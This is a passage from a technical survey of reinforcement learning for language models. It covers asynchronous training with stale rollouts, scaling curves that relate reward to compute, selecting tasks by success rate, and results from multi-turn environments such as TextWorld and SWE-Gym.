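*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) updates the copy of the model that generates responses while some responses are still unfinished. Generation pauses briefly to load the new weights, then continues those responses. One response can therefore contain tokens from many versions of the model, with those from the oldest version at the beginning.

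Piché and colleagues used PipelineRL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 128 processors, with importance ratios capped at 5. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional run with 32 updates per batch of rollouts. The factor of two is approximate because they estimated the conventional run's speed from a smaller set-up. They compared against 32 updates because that was the most that kept conventional training stable, and it diverged with 64. Some tokens in PipelineRL were older than any in the conventional runs, but the effective sample size was about the same as with eight updates per batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that limiting the delay in PipelineRL to four or eight updates worked equally well, and that PipelineRL reached a higher final level of performance than alternating generation and training.

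AReaL limits how many training steps old a rollout may be, usually to four for coding and eight for mathematics. Compared with a synchronous version of the same system, it cut the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.0 to 14.8 hours, a factor of 2.77, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1.6. Final scores were about the same. The table shows Fu and colleagues' results for the smaller model with different limits.

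| Maximum age, in training steps | Tokens processed per second | AIME 2024 with ordinary PPO | AIME 2024 with a separate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 42.0% | Same run |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 397,000 | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Allowing two steps of delay gave most of the gain in speed, and using a separate centre kept the loss of accuracy to about one point at delay limits of up to eight steps. Ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of four than with no limit, which suggests that results vary a lot by chance between runs.

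Hugging Face compared 16 open-source libraries, nearly all of which let generation and training overlap. The libraries handle old data by discarding old rollouts, limiting the queue, reweighting the data, or combining these methods. Four libraries let generation run only one batch ahead of training, and nine allow a limited queue of several batches. Discarding rollouts wastes the computation that produced them, while reweighting keeps them but adds noise.

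Long tasks make any fixed limit on delay harder to keep. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* found that a limit of four updates gave most of the possible speed on short responses, but less and less of it as responses grew. With a delay of 12 updates, every clipping and masking method it tested eventually failed, although truncated whole-rollout weights lasted longer than per-token ones. *COPC* (2026) reports better results from correcting the advantage estimates as well as the ratios. Its search agent trained stably, while most other asynchronous methods collapsed late in the run. The gains persisted at a delay of 64 updates, and the method ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

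### Had off-policy theory already solved this?

Much of the engineering predates its use in language models. As Piché and colleagues acknowledge, IMPALA separated acting from learning in 2018 and truncated its importance weights, and SEED RL changed the policy during an episode in 2019. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 with asynchronous PPO. AReaL took its separate centre from 2022 work by Jacob Hilton and colleagues. The theory also correctly predicts the main trade-off, which is that whole-rollout weights have too much variance, while per-token ratios have a bias that grows with the rollout's length.

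The theory's exact solutions were impractical. Importance weights for whole rollouts become useless after thousands of tokens unless the two policies are almost identical. A perfect value function would cancel drift, but none is available for partial proofs. Hilton's method keeps a running average of past model parameters, which Fu and colleagues considered too resource-intensive for large models, so they use the latest parameters instead. *DORA* (2026) calls a fixed limit on delay the standard condition for convergence guarantees in asynchronous optimisation, but a developer cannot use that condition to determine whether a delay of four updates or forty is safe for a particular model.

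The mismatch between two copies of a model with identical weights was a largely new problem. Marek and Ryabinin know of no earlier method that subtracts the expected score, and they attribute this to the intractable sum over actions that classical off-policy learning would have needed. That sum is intractable for a robot with continuous movements, but not for a game with a dozen buttons. The method was more likely missing because older systems seldom had a persistent gap between the policy that acted and the policy that learned.

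In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) question which copy of the model should improve through training. Importance sampling corrects the gradient for the training copy, but users receive answers from the generating copy. Their method records the generating copy's internal values and inserts them into the training copy's computation before calculating the gradient. They prove that score centering is the special case of this method that replays only the logits.

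On Sokoban puzzles, when a quantised copy of the model generated the rollouts, Sampler Replay with a rule that gives less weight to badly matched tokens solved 55.9%, compared with 45.6% for score centering. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods reached the same final performance, but score centering reached it sooner. Adding truncated ratios to score centering slowed learning in three of the larger tests, although Marek and Ryabinin had found the combination best for old data. Truncation therefore seems more useful against delay than against numerical mismatch, and when a run has both problems, it may be necessary to measure them separately.

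## What large training runs have tested: tasks, rewards, compute and algorithm

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections come from short runs on small models, and a method that leads after a few hundred updates may fall behind after several thousand. Since 2025, a few groups have spent over 100,000 GPU-hours each on finding out which choices matter in longer runs. (A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour.)

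### How much compute is at stake

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 400% (estimate) |

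The DeepSeek figures come from the company's technical report on the base model and its article in *Nature*. Those for Beam come from an announcement by its developer, Reflection, which used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks (672 hours) of reinforcement learning, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for less than four weeks, so the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining GPU-hours is at least 1.7. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), gives the same figures for reinforcement learning and reports over 100 million rollouts. Each rollout therefore took at most about four GPU-minutes on average, including the training on it.

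Counting GPU-hours overstates reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because much of the time goes into generating text, which uses processors less fully. A high share also doesn't guarantee a strong model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam as built for coding, reasoning and long tasks with tools, but according to the Korean summary, Beam scored below the similarly sized DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven of the nine measures in Reflection's own comparison.

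### A curve for reward against compute

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a way to compare training recipes before running them to the end. They trained mainly on mathematics problems with answer keys, using a model with 8 billion parameters, and regularly measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. To these measurements they fitted

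$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling with less compute.

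Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods, including PipelineRL and the CISPO loss. The table shows how its curve changed with the set-up.

| Set-up | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch size 768, about 14,000 tokens per response | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
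| Up to 32,000 tokens per response | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Short runs can be misleading. With the fitted values of $B$, 1.92 for the standard set-up and 1.70 for the largest batch, the standard set-up has made 90% of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and the largest batch only 37%. Someone comparing them at that point would probably choose the standard set-up's smaller batch, which has the lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling and passed the small model's final performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

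### What raised the ceiling and what changed only the speed

Khatri and colleagues first changed one thing at a time in a recipe close to GRPO. The largest measured effect came from computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it substantially. It made little difference whether they divided advantages by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all, even though dividing by the group's standard deviation in theory distorts the weight of easy and hard questions.

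The ScaleRL paper then reversed one choice at a time in its complete recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost no reversal now moved the ceiling by more than 0.02, the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, and going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt the larger one. One plausible reason for the small effects is that several of these changes protect against the same instability, so each adds less when another is already in place. Anyone who claims that a method "raises the ceiling" therefore needs to name the recipe it was added to.

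This also qualifies the earlier result that PipelineRL reaches a higher final level than alternating generation and training. The paper describes PipelineRL's effect on the final level inconsistently, and the difference was within the margin of error in the last set of tests. PipelineRL's gain in speed is well supported.

Training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of responses reached the length limit. Entropy was a less informative warning sign. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per update, but the run with the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks.

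### How well short runs predict long ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 stayed close to its prediction. This was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests, because by the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its gain at the halfway point and could add at most about three percentage points to its success rate. The test was still informative, because a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, wrongly predicted an eventual success rate of 100% from the same data.

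The choice of curve matters more when a run stops early. Written as a function of $\log C$, the saturating curve is a logistic function, which is almost straight around its midpoint. Data from that stretch fit a straight line about equally well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log\left(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $b$ the slope. But a straight line has no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 updates of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then continued to update 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that added 5,000 coding problems levelled off, as the saturating curve predicted. Both curves were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning benchmarks, where progress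 was noisy. A developer can thus extrapolate performance on the kind of task in the training set, but has weaker grounds for predicting what the model will learn to do elsewhere.

Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws in the game Craftax and tested them at ten to a hundred times the compute. The predictions were accurate, but the best achievable performance did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training, and the paper argues against the existence of such laws for arbitrary environments. No comparable study covers agents that use tools over many turns, a case Khatri and colleagues left to future work.

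The starting model also affects the curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower prediction error after pretraining had higher success rates after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation strengthened with more reinforcement learning, so further training did not make up for a weaker start. This agrees with the theory of coverage, although prediction error measures coverage only indirectly.

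### Choosing tasks by success rate

For a reward of 1 or 0, the square of the reward equals the reward itself. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If a task's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward's variance is $p(1 - p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p = 1/2$. With the success rate as the baseline, this variance is also the average squared advantage, so tasks that the model solves about half the time give the strongest signal.

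The difference in progress is larger still. For a right-or-wrong choice with success rate $p$, the gradient with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, the same gradient that leads to ray interference. A small gradient step changes the logit in proportion to $p(1-p)$, and $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. One step therefore improves the success rate in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$, which is about 640 times as large at 50% as at 1%.

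Grouping attempts adds a further obstacle, because DAPO has to replace every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The table shows how much sampling this requires with eight attempts per group.

| Success rate | Variance | Groups with mixed results | Attempts generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 8 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 34% | 24 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.8% | About 1,000 |

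Larger groups do not avoid this, since a prompt with success rate $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average to produce its first success. Suppose half the prompts in a pool have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%. Only 7% of the groups that pass the filter come from the hard half, so refilling the batch adds mostly easier tasks. The filter doesn't cause this imbalance, as the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway.

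Khatri and colleagues dropped the uninformative groups without replacing them, because refilling would have left some of their processors waiting for others. They also permanently removed any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. Hard problems stayed in the pool, so the model could still learn from them later. Each of the two changes raised the ceiling in the first round of tests.

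In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only on problems it had failed in all of 128 attempts, and it forgot how to solve many easier ones. When problems with a success rate of 30% to 60% made up half of the training set, this forgetting largely disappeared, and performance on the hard problems dropped only slightly. Adding problems with a success rate of 60% to 90% did not help and sometimes hurt. Qu and colleagues had found a stronger conflict between easy and hard problems, so the right mixture probably depends on the model and on how closely the problems are related.

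### More attempts or more updates?

Once the tasks are fixed, a budget of $C$ rollouts divides into

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of attempts at each and $M$ the number of updates. With a million rollouts and 32 problems per batch, for example, a developer can make about 3,900 updates with eight attempts per problem or 244 with 128.

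Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested such divisions in about 120,000 GPU-hours of training. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On problems with an initial success rate of 30% to 60%, it reached 512, and 2,048 attempts gave no further improvement. On problems solved at most one time in sixteen, it levelled off sooner, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model still could not solve. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, 512 attempts led to overfitting.

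In a simple theoretical analysis of a bandit with a separate parameter for each action, more updates are better than more attempts. This result does not hold for language models, where problems interfere with one another through shared weights. Training progressed more evenly across problems with more attempts per problem. The number of problems per batch mattered less, provided it was large enough to keep training stable.

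The best regularisation also depended on difficulty. A KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus helped on the easier problems, where the model's outputs otherwise lost variety too early. On the hard ones, the same terms made training unstable, and removing them gave higher rewards.

### From simple to complex environments

The mathematics and coding studies above used tasks that end after one response. Wang and Ammanabrolu studied tasks with many turns at a much smaller scale, varying the environment, the reward and the policy. Most of their experiments used TextWorld, a text game in which the agent walks through rooms and handles objects to complete a quest. The table shows the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO in one version of the game and tested in others. Quests take at least four steps, except in the last column, where they take eight.

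| Trained on | 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8 rooms, 3 objects | 8 rooms, 12 objects | 4 rooms, 6 objects, longer quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 40% | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 50% | 68% | 51% | 21% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 54% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| The test version itself | 54% | 68% | 51% | 59% |

Practice with many rooms transferred well. In the game with eight rooms and twelve objects, a model trained with only three objects did as well as one trained on that version. Transfer to longer quests was weak, with models scoring 21% or less, compared with 59% after direct training. Simple environments therefore seem a good place to start training but a poor substitute for training on long tasks.

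Training on more varied tasks helped in two other environments. On ALFWorld's household tasks, training on one type of task gave 59% success across all types. Spreading the same amount of data over four types gave 80%, but using all six gave 74%. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, training on five software projects raised the score on all five to 22%, compared with 11% after training on one.

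The policy's starting point mattered even more. Wang and Ammanabrolu counted one demonstration as ten practice episodes and divided a fixed budget between the two. They recommend 60 demonstrations followed by 400 episodes, which gave 85% on the simple game and 59% on the longer quest. But 100 demonstrations without any reinforcement learning gave 95% and 55%, and 80 demonstrations with 200 episodes gave 95% and 35%. These results are too erratic to establish a best ratio, but they show that a few perfect demonstrations can transfer better than practice alone, since 5,000 episodes without demonstrations reached only 12% on the longer quest. Demonstrations from a different environment made training collapse.

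More frequent rewards usually helped, as theory suggests, but not always. In TextWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO succeeded 41% of the time with a reward only at the end, 29% with a reward about every three steps and 58% with one at almost every step. With RLOO, the figures were 35%, 55% and 55%. On SWE-Gym, rewarding the share of tests passed gave a score of 22%, compared with 4.2% for a reward that required every test to pass. Using tests written by language models instead of the real ones gave 7.2% and 9.3%. The 22% is tentative because there were only 25 evaluation tasks and the score was itself the share of tests passed, the same quantity the better reward measured.

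The algorithm made a large difference for the small model. On the simple game, the model went from 15% before training to 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and only 18% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model did almost equally well with PPO and RLOO on the simple game, at 98% and 97%, but on the longer quest it reached 72% with PPO, 47% with RLOO and 36% with GRPO. The paper's closing advice ranks both PPO and GRPO above RLOO, but its TextWorld results contradict this. Those results fit better with the evidence that a critic helps most when tasks have many turns.
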